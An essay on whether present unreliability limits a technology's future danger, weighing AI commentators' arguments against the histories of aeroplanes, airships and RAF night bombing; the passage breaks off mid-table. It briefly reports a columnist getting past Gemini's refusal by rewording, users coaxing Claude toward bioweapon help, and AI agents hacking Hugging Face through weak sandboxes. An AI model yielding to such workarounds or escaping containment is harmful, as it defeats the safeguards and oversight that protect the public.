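# Does a technology's present unreliability predict that its future danger will be limited?

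## The argument from present errors to limited danger

New technologies often fail. Early aircraft crashed, early rockets exploded, and the AI systems of the 2020s produce made-up facts and fail to follow instructions. Many people find these failures reassuring, because they infer that a machine that cannot do simple things is no great threat now and probably never will be. This argument appears in newspaper columns and academic papers. In 2026 it is usually about artificial intelligence, especially the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next.

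Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology fails often today.
2. A high error rate now means a high error rate later (the *persistence assumption*).
3. A technology which often fails cannot do great harm (the *harm assumption*).
4. Therefore the technology will never be very dangerous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Since the failures are usually a matter of record, the dispute is usually over the two assumptions, which people seldom state. If only the persistence assumption is false, the technology is harmless for now, but the reassurance lasts only until the failures are fixed, which may take a long time. If the harm assumption is false, the technology may be able to do great harm today despite its faults.

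Few people would claim that these two premises hold without exception. In a milder version of the argument, frequent failure now is evidence that great danger later is less likely. A few counterexamples don't refute that version, so it is useful to know when the premises hold and when they don't.

### Who makes the argument

The columnist Ann Coulter (2026) makes this argument plainly in *The Secret's Out*. She writes that it is hard to scare her about AI while her Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) still gets stuck under the couch. She had asked Google's chatbot Gemini to correct only the punctuation in her columns, but it cut sentences without telling her. xAI's chatbot Grok would not punctuate them at all. She thinks talk of machines going rogue can wait until they can punctuate correctly.

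Two details of the essay weaken its conclusion. First, Coulter looks forward to the cures and inventions that AI will deliver, so she does not really hold the persistence assumption. She expects AI to overcome the failures that would prevent those benefits. Second, when Gemini refused to process one column because of its content, she got around this safeguard by changing a few words. A machine's errors include failures of restraint as well as skill, and frequent failures of restraint make it more dangerous.

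Michael Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law site Patent Docs, gives reasons for both assumptions. He argues that errors will persist because an LLM produces statistically likely text rather than looking facts up, which makes hallucination, the generation of false statements, part of the design. He grants that several techniques reduce hallucination, including giving the model retrieved documents and training it on human feedback, but he sees no credible way to eliminate it. He adds that training text is running out and that larger models bring diminishing returns.

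His point about design is not enough to support his conclusion, because an error rate can fall a thousandfold without ever reaching zero. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about diminishing returns, which is an empirical forecast. The most direct test of that forecast is the growth of AI agents' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete at a stated success rate).

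Borella imagines an AI-controlled robotic system in charge of building a nuclear power plant. Even a 2% hallucination rate would end in catastrophe, he argues, because the project involves tens of thousands of decisions. He concludes that people will stay in the loop wherever a confident wrong answer is worse than none, as in air traffic control or surgical robotics. His version of the harm assumption is therefore a forecast that institutions won't hand a dangerous job to a machine with that error rate. This seems plausible for nuclear plants, but it requires owners who know the error rate and bear the consequences of the errors. It also offers no protection against people who want the harm, such as a fraudster who sends out faked videos and doesn't need a truthful model. Borella concedes much of this. He calls AI-generated misinformation a major problem, and he worries about governments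 or rogue actors who use AI for surveillance or cyberweapons.

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis makes a related argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He classes four flaws of current models as ordinary engineering problems: confabulation (also called hallucination), bias, sycophancy (flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and the difficulty of making a system pursue what people actually want. He finds no evidence in them of a machine that could make humanity obsolete. This claim is more modest than Borella's, since a lack of evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is limited.

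El Louadi is reassured by catastrophic failure rates that, he writes, have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, while Borella is reassured by errors that will not go away. They have different failures in mind, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, if falling error rates and lasting ones are both reassuring, it is unclear how much the error rate contributes to the reassurance.

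Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, starts from the same errors in his June 2025 essay *LLMs* but reaches the opposite conclusion. He describes models that confabulate nonstop and cannot keep to their instructions. Anthropic, for example, instructs its chatbot Claude not to help users build biological weapons, but users can get it to do so with some coaxing. He adds that this is not getting better, which brings him close to the persistence assumption, at least for LLMs. But he rejects the harm assumption. He argues that if such a model is connected to systems that let it act, for example by sending out instructions over the internet, its unpredictability becomes the hazard. He calls the use of LLMs as agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) an accident waiting to happen.

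By October 2026, after a run of incidents involving agents from OpenAI and then Anthropic, Marcus (2026) wanted companies to withdraw such agents until they could fix them, as with a car that has defective brakes, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. The comparison is apt because brakes are dangerous when they fail. A few days earlier, he had warned on television that AI would kill people, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

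Marcus does not expect human extinction, though. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) dismisses a former lab employee's warning that humans might be extinct within five years, while allowing that superintelligent machines will presumably arrive at some point. His reason, given in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), is that humans are too widely spread, too genetically varied and too resilient to wipe out. This reasoning does not depend on the models' mistakes. "Dangerous" can mean deadly or capable of ending the species, and someone can doubt that AI is dangerous in the second sense without relying on its error rates.

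Other sceptics about AI catastrophe have different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not at all worried about AI wiping out humanity. He was also untroubled that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. He is confident because he thinks these environments can be fixed, and as he describes them, the agents are, if anything, reliable. The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues from limited capability, saying that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that scaling up LLMs will not be enough. He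 still expects more "cyber mayhem" if the AI companies carry on as they are.

### Reliability, capability, exposure and danger

"It doesn't work" can mean several things, and the argument from errors looks stronger when those meanings are confused. *Reliability* is how consistently a technology does what its users intend under stated conditions. The *error rate* is how often it fails by a stated standard, measured per attempt, hour or mile. *Capability* is what a technology can do at least some of the time, so a program that solves a hard problem on one try in ten is capable of solving it, though not reliably. *Exposure* is how much people use a technology and how many people its failures or successes can affect. *Danger* is the harm we should expect from it, whether through accidents or deliberate use.

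A little bookkeeping shows how these fit together. Suppose people use a technology N times, a fraction e of the uses fail, a failure does harm F on average and a success does harm S on average. Then

danger = N × [e × F + (1 − e) × S]

The error rate is only one of the four quantities. With a kitchen appliance, S (the harm done by successes) is close to zero, so fewer errors mean less danger. With a weapon, most of the harm to the people it is used against comes from S, so errors reduce that harm. The harm assumption supposes both that failures do little damage (F is small) and that successes are too rare to add up to much harm. The first supposition is false for Borella's nuclear plant, which is why he needs people to keep the machine out of the control room.

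Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In engineering, reliability means that a thing meets its specification over time under given conditions. Safety means the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

One of her examples of a reliable but unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had thought through how they would interact.

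Her example of unreliable but safe behavior is human operators who ignore a prescribed procedure when following it would be dangerous. Such operators are unreliable by the engineering definition, but they have prevented accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators followed their instructions, and that contributed to the accident.

The same gap exists in whole organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees can compromise safety by doing their jobs reliably, when those jobs serve some other goal. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station. It reinforced the message that the schedule came before other goals, whatever managers said about safety.

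Leveson corrects engineers who infer safety from reliability. The argument from present errors makes a stranger inference, from unreliability to a kind of safety. Her thesis counts against this inference too, because it holds that neither property determines the other. It does not establish that unreliable things are dangerous, and a few examples are not enough to estimate how often systems are reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. Her notion of safety is also narrower than the absence of danger, because it covers accidents but not intentional harm.

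She also uses a gun to illustrate exposure. Firing it away from yourself in the middle of an empty desert harms nobody, but doing the same in a crowded shopping mall may kill somebody, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

### Chained tasks and repeated attempts

Whether a given error rate protects anyone depends heavily on the shape of the task. Two simple cases mark the extremes.

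A *chained task* succeeds only if every one of its steps succeeds. If each step works with probability p, and the steps are independent of one another, all n of them work with probability

p^n

If a tool gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%. Borella's example has the same form. At a 2% error rate, 10,000 decisions produce about 200 mistakes, and the chance of making none is effectively zero. The harm assumption looks most plausible for chains of steps like these, because someone whose plan needs all 20 steps to succeed will probably fail with a tool that gets one in ten wrong.

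However, the overall success rate is sensitive to small changes in the reliability of each step. If the system can notice a failed step and retry it once, the step fails only if both tries fail. Its success rate then rises from 90% to 99%, and that of the 20-step chain rises from 12% to 82%. Because a modest improvement in each step can make a useless system useful, a very low overall score today is weak evidence that the score will still be very low in a few years.

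*Repeated attempts* are the opposite situation: many tries are allowed and one success is enough. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A method that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Fourteen tries are enough to make a success more likely than not. An observer who scored the method on single attempts would report a 95% error rate and might well not take it seriously.

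Real tasks often combine chains of steps with repeated attempts. Take the 20-step chain again, without the retries, so that it fails 88% of the time. Someone who can run the whole chain 20 times has a 92.5% chance of at least one complete success. In his complaint about the Hugging Face incident, Newport likens OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one of them avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Each drive is a chain, and the fleet is a set of repeated attempts. Unlike the formulas, his comparison also includes the people hurt in the crashes. Repetition helps the person making the attempts only as long as that person loses little from the failures.

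Both formulas assume that outcomes are independent, which is a big assumption in practice. If failures are correlated, so that one underlying cause tends to make many steps fail or succeed together, a chain succeeds more often than p^n. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 12%. For repeated attempts, correlation lowers the chance of at least one success. Suppose half of all targets are immune to a method and the other half fall to it 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 5%, but 100 tries against one randomly chosen target now produce a success only about half the time, because the method never works on an immune target. An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can spread the tries across many targets and regain most of the advantage of repetition.

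Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each try succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure carries a one-in-five chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, however many times the attacker plans to try, compared with 99.4% without detection. Something like the harm assumption can therefore hold even where repeated attempts seem to rule it out, provided that somebody is watching and reacts in time. But attackers can also learn from failures, which raises their chance of success.

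Gregory Lewis draws a similar contrast in his essay *General capability* (August 2026), which argues that AI capability has no good scale, so a given gain in test score could correspond to a large or a tiny gain in what people care about. He suggests that for some tasks only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts. An autopilot, for example, is useless unless it gives the correct control inputs practically always. For other tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and a higher one is a bonus.

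Lewis offers this as a "perhaps", without data, and he is writing about usefulness. Applied to danger, the idea still makes the harm assumption easier to judge. A high error rate is a real obstacle to a harmful act that requires reliability, as flying a plane does, and people can reasonably relax while the rate stays high. But if the act needs to succeed only once, like a scientific breakthrough, people can infer very little from the error rate unless they also know how many attempts are possible and what the consequences of each failure are.

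### The choice of cases

Arithmetic cannot show which pattern a real technology will follow or whether its error rate will fall, so the following sections examine eight cases: aeroplanes, rigid airships, British night bombing in the Second World War, rockets and ballistic missiles, the Predator drone, self-driving cars, quantum computers as a threat to encryption, and break-ins by AI agents.

Each technology chosen had to have a measured early error rate, since otherwise the claim that it often failed is just an impression. The set also had to include some technologies for which early failure correctly predicted limited danger and some for which it did not. A list of only famous successes would have refuted the inference simply because of how the cases were selected.

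The eight cases are not a random sample, since there is no register of all technologies to draw one from. Good failure statistics exist mostly where a government or company had reason to count crashes and misses, which tilts the list towards war and transport. Inventions that people gave up on early tend to leave few figures behind. The outcomes of several older cases were also well known before the cases were chosen. The fraction of the eight that supports the inference therefore shouldn't be read as a probability. One clear counterexample refutes either assumption as a rule without exceptions. For the milder version, in which early errors are merely evidence, the cases are useful for details about what made an error rate fall or stay the same, and whether the harm required a long chain of successes or just one.

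## Aeroplanes and rigid airships, 1900 to 1940

Around 1900, engineers were working on both aeroplanes and rigid airships. An aeroplane is heavier than air and stays up because its wings push air downwards as it moves. A rigid airship floats because its long metal frame holds bags of light gas, usually hydrogen. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin flew his first one in Germany in July 1900. Both technologies failed often in their early years. By 1940 the aeroplane was a major weapon of war, while the rigid airship had gone out of use.

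### The predictions of 1903

In December 1903, neither aeroplanes nor airships clearly had the better prospects. *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, an article published that month, treated two recent wrecks as evidence of weak points in both types. The Lebaudy, a French airship with a partly rigid structure, had hit trees while landing. The aeroplane was the Aerodrome, built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington.

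Langley had good reason for confidence. In 1896 one of his unpiloted models flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds, according to Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, and the US Army later paid him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched it with the engineer Charles Manly aboard, and it fell straight into the Potomac River. Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* recounts that Manly and Langley blamed the launch mechanism. Manly survived both that attempt and a second on 8 December, when the rear wings began to fold up before the machine had reached the end of the rail.

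Two days after the October failure, The New York Times published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), an essay from the Experimental Aircraft Association, quotes its reasoning. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might achieve flight in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. The editorial relied on the persistence assumption, and its estimate was wrong because it was based on the pace of evolution. The Wrights had built and flown three gliders in three years and tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel.

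The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious argument that autumn, in an essay he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. A machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might therefore carry a button around a room, but larger copies would carry less in proportion to their size, and perhaps none could carry a man. Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would drop, and that any breakdown in the air would be fatal, whereas a ship with a broken engine still floats. Finally, he wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless someone first discovers a new force or material.

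Newcomb's scaling law is correct for exact copies, and he admitted that a builder could escape it by changing the design. The law helps to explain Langley's trouble, since the full-size Aerodrome was largely an enlarged model and its frame was too weak. But lift also depends on speed. For a machine of length L flying at speed v, weight grows as L³ and lift as L²v², so the speed it needs grows only as the square root of L. A copy twice as large has to fly about 41% faster, which requires a better engine. Newcomb was also wrong about breakdowns, because an aeroplane without power can glide. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's verdict that such long flights were impossible.

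Newcomb pointed out that the same law has the opposite effect on airships. Their lift grows with volume but their air resistance grows only with surface area, so larger airships perform better. He expected that if people were to fly with existing knowledge, they would do it in airships, perhaps 200 feet across and at least four times as long.

### How quickly flying became safer

Nobody kept worldwide records of early flying, so all the figures are estimates. One of the fullest came from Paris in January 1914, in a cable that two New Zealand newspapers printed as Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914) and Taranaki Daily News' *Aerial Navigation* (1914). Dividing its miles by its deaths gives the last column here:

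| Year | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 27,500 | 3 | about 9,200 |
| 1910 | 600,000 | 29 | about 21,000 |
| 1911 | 2,312,000 | 78 | about 30,000 |
| 1912 | 12,500,000 | 140 | about 89,000 |

The death counts are probably about right. A 1911 article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* gives 64 deaths in America and Europe for the first ten months of that year, almost exactly the same pace. The mileages are much less certain. *Safety in the Air* (1918) quotes the London Observer's aviation correspondent, who put the 1911 figure at 4,900 miles per death. *Dangers of Aviation* (1912) reported the Aero Club's figure for France alone, which was about 62,000 miles per death. The correspondent's number looks too low. It implies fewer than 400,000 miles of flying worldwide, but French airmen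 alone flew more than a million miles across country that year.

The Aero Club's data also imply, very roughly, one death for every 1,000 to 1,500 hours in the air. The club offered its figures as proof that people exaggerated the dangers of aviation. The same newspaper column reported that Suzanne Bernard, aged 19, had just died while taking the test for her pilot's certificate.

Figures for miles flown per death vary between sources, but the trend is upward. The Observer's correspondent started from 300 miles per death in 1908 and forecast at least 350,000 for 1917, excluding deaths in combat. According to USPS, the American postal service, US airmail pilots died at a rate of one per 97,493 miles in 1919 and one per 1.3 million several years later. The US Army had one death per 505,192 miles in 1923, and the magazine Time attributed the gap between the army and the mail to stunts and combat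 training. In the second half of 1930, one passenger died for every 543,294 miles of miscellaneous civil flying, which excludes the scheduled airlines, according to *Aeroplane Accidents in U.S.A.* (1931).

Even the airlines' safety improved unevenly. Time's *Science Safety Upstairs* lists 22 million passenger-miles per passenger death in 1933, 10 million in 1936, 22 million again in 1938 and 82 million in 1939. (A plane with ten passengers covers ten passenger-miles in every mile, so these numbers can't be compared directly with those given earlier.) The 1939 figure reflects only two fatal crashes, which killed nine passengers in total, and one more crash of the same size would have lowered it considerably.

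Airmail safety also worsened sharply in 1934, when the US government handed the mail to army pilots in the middle of winter. Many had little practice at flying by night or on instruments. They had 57 crashes and 12 deaths in 1.5 million miles, according to *June 1, 1934*, or one death per 125,000 miles. That is close to the airmail's death rate in 1919, although the aircraft were 15 years newer. Accident rates depend on the pilots and the weather as well as the aircraft.

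The number of deaths also depends on how far people fly. On the Paris figures, the death rate per mile fell about ninetyfold between 1908 and 1912, but annual deaths rose from 1 to 140 because people flew 12,500 times as far.

### The record of the rigid airship

Germany built 84 Zeppelins during the First World War and lost more than 60 of them, roughly half to enemy action and half to accidents. One accident, a fire at the Ahlhorn naval base in January 1918, destroyed five airships in their sheds within minutes. In October 1917, high winds scattered a force of eleven airships over England and France, and Germany lost five of them.

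German airships killed 557 people and injured 1,358 in about 50 raids on Britain. At first the defenders could do little, because ordinary bullets made only small holes in the gas bags. From autumn 1916 British pilots had explosive and incendiary bullets that set the hydrogen alight, and the airships had to fly so high that their crews could hardly aim. German aeroplanes, which began their main raids on England only in 1917, killed about 850 people there.

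After the war, engineers built fewer and larger rigid airships. Accidents destroyed six of the dozen or so that first flew in 1921 or later:

| Airship | Lost | Gas | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R38 (built in Britain for the US Navy) | August 1921 | Hydrogen | Broke up during turning trials | 44 |
| Shenandoah (US) | September 1925 | Helium | Broke up in a squall | 14 |
| R101 (Britain) | October 1930 | Hydrogen | Hit the ground in bad weather and burned | 48 |
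| Akron (US) | April 1933 | Helium | Crashed into the sea in a storm | 73 |
| Macon (US) | February 1935 | Helium | Lost its upper fin in a gust and came down at sea | 2 |
| Hindenburg (Germany) | May 1937 | Hydrogen | Burned while landing | 36 |

The list leaves out older ships such as the Dixmude, a Zeppelin that Germany had surrendered to France, which disappeared with about 50 people aboard in 1923. Accidents destroyed over a third of the wartime Zeppelins and about half of the later airships. But the later ships stayed in service longer and flew further, so losses per mile may well have fallen. The Graf Zeppelin flew more than a million miles between 1928 and 1937 without killing a passenger. However, it was one ship with an unusually experienced crew, so its record is weak evidence about rigid airships in general, and the US Navy lost four of the five rigid airships it ordered.

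An observer who inferred from the airship's early failures that its danger would be limited would have been roughly right. Airship raids did real harm and frightened far more people than they hurt, but in four years they killed fewer people than a single bad night of bombing could kill in the Second World War.

The same reasoning failed for the aeroplane, and only partly because it assumed that unreliability would persist. The aeroplanes that bombed London in 1917 were still very dangerous to their own crews. The thesis *Quite Young Limbs That Bled* found that even in the US Army Air Service, more men died violently outside combat than in it. Armies accepted those losses and kept flying, so the aeroplane did serious harm long before it became reliable by the standards of 1939.

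### Why the aeroplane improved faster

*Dangers of Aviation* summarises the 1912 argument of John Ledeboer, a British writer on aviation, that the accidents themselves proved the aeroplane sound in principle. He traced every accident to an inexperienced pilot, a weak structure or a faulty design, and thought all of these would disappear with experience. As evidence, he said that two years earlier pilots had thought a wind of ten miles an hour too dangerous to fly in, but now they treated twenty or thirty knots as a pleasant breeze. He added that people could gain this experience only by flying, so they had at least learned something from the deaths.

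He was right about aeroplanes, but airship engineers could have made the same argument, since they usually found a cause they could fix. R38's designers had not properly allowed for the forces on the hull in a turn, and the Macon was flying with a damaged section near its fins that the navy had not finished strengthening. A failure rate falls only if somebody fixes the fault, builds again and then flies enough to find the next one. This process, called *reliability growth*, was much cheaper and quicker with aeroplanes.

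The Wrights spent about $1,000 on their 1903 machine. The airship Akron cost more than $5 million, roughly fifty times the price of a DC-3, the leading airliner of the later 1930s. The warring countries built well over 150,000 aeroplanes between 1914 and 1918, whereas all countries together have completed fewer than 200 rigid airships. In wartime, air forces replaced their front-line fighters every year or so. Britain began the R101 programme in 1924, flew the ship in 1929, lost it in 1930 and then gave up on airships altogether, so it never applied any lessons from the crash to a later airship.

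Much of this difference follows from Newcomb's own law. He had deduced that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. He took this as a reason for pessimism, but it meant that an inventor could build an aeroplane in a workshop, crash it and repair it. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only about 1.1 kilograms, so a rigid airship has to be enormous before it can lift its own frame. Zeppelin's first was 420 feet long. Newcomb's law made large airships efficient, but the size it required made every experiment with them expensive.

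Size caused trouble in bad weather as well. A large airship had a top speed of around 80 miles an hour and a hull as long as an ocean liner, so gusts could put very different loads on different parts of it. On the ground it needed a giant shed, and sometimes hundreds of men to hold it. Hydrogen made accidents deadlier, but three of the six airships in the table used helium, which does not burn, and bad weather brought down all three.

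It is hard to say how much of the airship's failure was physically unavoidable. Governments and investors stopped funding airships partly because aeroplanes were improving so quickly, and without funding, airships stopped improving. Engineers might have solved the weather problem by building a thousand more airships, but nobody built them, in large part because each one cost so much.

### What an observer could have measured in 1910

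Early deaths would have misled an observer about which aircraft would become more dangerous. Aeroplanes had killed more than 30 people by the end of 1910, while the first deaths aboard a Zeppelin came in September 1913, according to *1913 in aviation*. A month later another naval Zeppelin burned in the air and killed all 28 people aboard, as RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1913* records. Before the war a German airline carried more than 30,000 people in Zeppelins without a death. The airship also looked like the better bomber, because in 1910 a Zeppelin could carry about twenty passengers and most aeroplanes could carry one.

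Counting wrecked machines would have been more useful, but a high wreck rate alone would not have distinguished airships from aeroplanes. Storms, fires and accidents had destroyed five of the first seven Zeppelins by the end of 1910, and aeroplanes also crashed frequently.

The clearest difference was that aeroplanes were getting new trials much faster than airships. On the Paris estimate, the number of airmen rose from 5 in 1908 to 50 in 1909 and 500 in 1910, and the miles they flew rose 600-fold over the same period. Zeppelin had needed ten years to build seven airships. The observer could also have compared how quickly each technology recovered from a failure. After a serious crash in July 1905, the Wrights rebuilt their machine with a larger elevator and flew it 24 miles that October. Zeppelin's fourth airship burned in August 1908, and its replacement, funded by a public appeal that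 raised about six million marks, did not fly until the following May.

An observer with these figures could reasonably have bet that the aeroplane's failure rate would fall faster, but could not have been sure. The trend in deaths per mile rested on one death in 1908 and three in 1909, and it is easier to see that the cost and pace of trials were the right things to measure once the outcome is known. The German armed forces had much of the same information and went on to order dozens of Zeppelins.

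## British night bombing, 1941 to 1945

By 1941 engineers had largely worked out how to keep aeroplanes in the air. Bomber Command was the part of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) that attacked Germany, and in the first half of that year fewer than 2% of the aircraft it sent out at night went missing, according to *Bombing the European Axis Powers* (Davis, 2006). But its crews usually couldn't find their targets.

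British bombers flew at night because some daylight raids had lost as many as half of their aircraft, according to War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn*. At night a navigator relied mostly on dead reckoning, working out the aircraft's position from speed, heading, time and an estimate of the wind. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that on 61% of a sample of 178 sorties (flights by one aircraft) from 1941, the navigator never fixed the aircraft's position by landmarks, stars or radio bearings.

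### The Butt Report

Early in the war, Bomber Command relied almost entirely on what crews reported on their return. By 1941 it was fitting some bombers with cameras that took a picture as the bombs fell. That August David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared 633 of these night photographs from June and July with the crews' claims. Lord Cherwell, scientific adviser to Prime Minister Winston Churchill, had asked for the study.

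The British official history gives Butt's results in *Opening of the Strategic Offensive*. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets, one in three had come within five miles. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, which were close and easy to recognise, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. It was two in five at full moon and one in fifteen with no moon.

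These figures exclude the third or so of all sorties in which the aircraft did not claim an attack, for example because it broke down, got lost or turned back. So only about two in nine of the bombers that set out came within five miles of the target.

Five miles is also a generous standard, because a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of which would normally be farmland. About 49% of the bombs the command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

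Senior officers disputed the statistics. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, thought such poor bombing could not have caused the damage already known. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of sorties. He also suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later took over the command, believed the cameras went to the best crews. Butt conceded that crews had taken nearly half of the photographs at some moment other than when they released their bombs.

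The broad result held up, although the objections about weather and sampling were fair and the exact fractions may well be off. When the RAF plotted photographs that crews claimed to have taken over the port of Stettin in September 1941, most showed places more than four miles from the city centre. Peirse had himself estimated in October 1940 that only one aircraft in three attacked its main target on shorter flights, and one in five on longer ones. Cherwell told Churchill that however inaccurate Butt's figures were, they were striking enough to make better navigation a supreme priority, and the head of the RAF, Sir Charles Portal, agreed.

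### From factories to cities

Better navigation would take time, but the RAF could meanwhile reduce its error rate by choosing larger targets. Suppose bombs fall evenly over a circle with a five-mile radius. About one in 785 would hit a factory covering a tenth of a square mile. If the target were instead a town covering ten square miles, about one in eight would count as a hit, with no improvement in the crews' skill.

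Portal had seen this a year before Butt. In July 1940, when he led Bomber Command, the Air Staff gave him ten aircraft plants and depots to attack. He replied that average crews could find only three of them with any certainty, even by moonlight. He also objected that most were in thinly populated country, where the many bombs that missed would "hit nothing else of importance". In the earlier formula for danger, he wanted a higher F, the harm done by each failure.

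Britain moved towards bombing cities in stages. In December 1940 Bomber Command made its first deliberate attack on a city centre, at Mannheim, in retaliation for the German raid on Coventry a month earlier. In July 1941 the Air Ministry told crews to attack railway yards in and around the Ruhr when the moon was bright and whole cities when it was not. Davis notes that the yards lay among workers' houses, so bombs that missed them could still serve the aim of attacking cities.

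After the Butt Report, Air Ministry planners gave up calculating aiming errors and studied what German bombs had done to British towns. Coventry had received about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. By the planners' index, activity in the city fell by 63% and took 35 days to recover. They supposed that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery. In September 1941 they applied this to 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants:

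- one raid a month on each town requires 15,000,000 / 800 = 18,750 tons on target
- if only 25% of aircraft attack the target, the force must set out with 75,000 tons
- at three tons per aircraft, that is 25,000 sorties a month
- at 100 sorties per squadron, that is 250 squadrons of 16 aircraft, or 4,000 bombers

Portal told Churchill that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months. As in the earlier arithmetic, his calculation relied on more attempts to make up for a low success rate. With perfect accuracy, 1,000 bombers would have been enough. Churchill pointed out that better aim would quadruple the force's effect without another aircraft, and he doubted that bombing alone could decide the war. Bomber Command never came close to 4,000. Even in March 1944, it had a daily average of 974 aircraft ready with crews (Webster and Frankland, 1961, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany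 1939-1945*).

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry issued what became known as the area bombing directive. It made the morale of German civilians, and industrial workers in particular, Bomber Command's main target. The next day Portal wrote to make clear that the aiming points were to be built-up areas, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Harris took charge a week later.

In March Cherwell supplied a supporting calculation. He estimated that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless and that an average bomber would drop 40 tons before it was lost. If Britain built 10,000 bombers by mid-1943 and half of their bombs hit Germany's 58 largest towns, about a third of Germans would lose their homes. Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, expected only 7,000 bombers and a quarter of the bombs on target, so the towns would be hit by about a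 third of the tonnage Cherwell had assumed.

*Opening of the Strategic Offensive* treats the failure to find and hit smaller targets as a large part of the explanation for Britain's bombing of cities. Without that failure, supporters of attacks on oil plants and factories would have had a much stronger case. There were also other reasons for bombing cities. Churchill had wanted to spread bombs widely over them since the first attacks on London in 1940. Portal believed that German morale was weaker than British morale, and after France fell in June 1940, bombers were Britain's only weapon for striking Germany directly.

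### How the bombing became more accurate

The first new navigation aid was Gee, which crews used in a raid on Essen in March 1942. Ground stations in Britain sent out radio pulses, and the navigator worked out the aircraft's position from the small differences in their arrival times. Gee had a range of about 300 miles, but a fix could still be wrong by several miles, according to the Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*. In April, 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne by Gee alone, and some of their bombs fell ten miles away. A month later, most of the crews sent to Mannheim bombed burning forests instead, and many came home certain they had recognised the town.

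In August 1942 the RAF formed the Pathfinders, who flew ahead to find and mark the target for the other bombers. Oboe, introduced that December, used two ground stations that measured their distance from an aircraft, kept it on a set track and signalled when to release. A pair of stations could control only one aircraft at a time, so the RAF used Oboe mainly for the Pathfinders' markers. H2S, introduced in January 1943, was a radar set inside the bomber that gave a rough picture of the ground, distinguishing towns from fields and water. It worked at any distance from Britain.

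The RAF changed how it measured accuracy over the years, so the following figures do not form a single series. The first comes from Butt and the rest from the Air Ministry.

| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 1941 | Aircraft recorded as attacking that came within five miles | 33% |
| Seven months before Gee | Aircraft sent to inland German towns outside the Ruhr that attacked the target area | 23% |
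| First five months of Gee | Same measure | 29% |
| August 1942 to January 1943 | Aircraft sent that attacked the target area, on the nine Pathfinder raids that beat expectations | 41% (25% expected) |
| First half of 1943 | Effectiveness of raids led by Oboe, compared with earlier Pathfinder raids | At least three times as high |
| Late in the war | Bombs within three miles of the aiming point | 95% |

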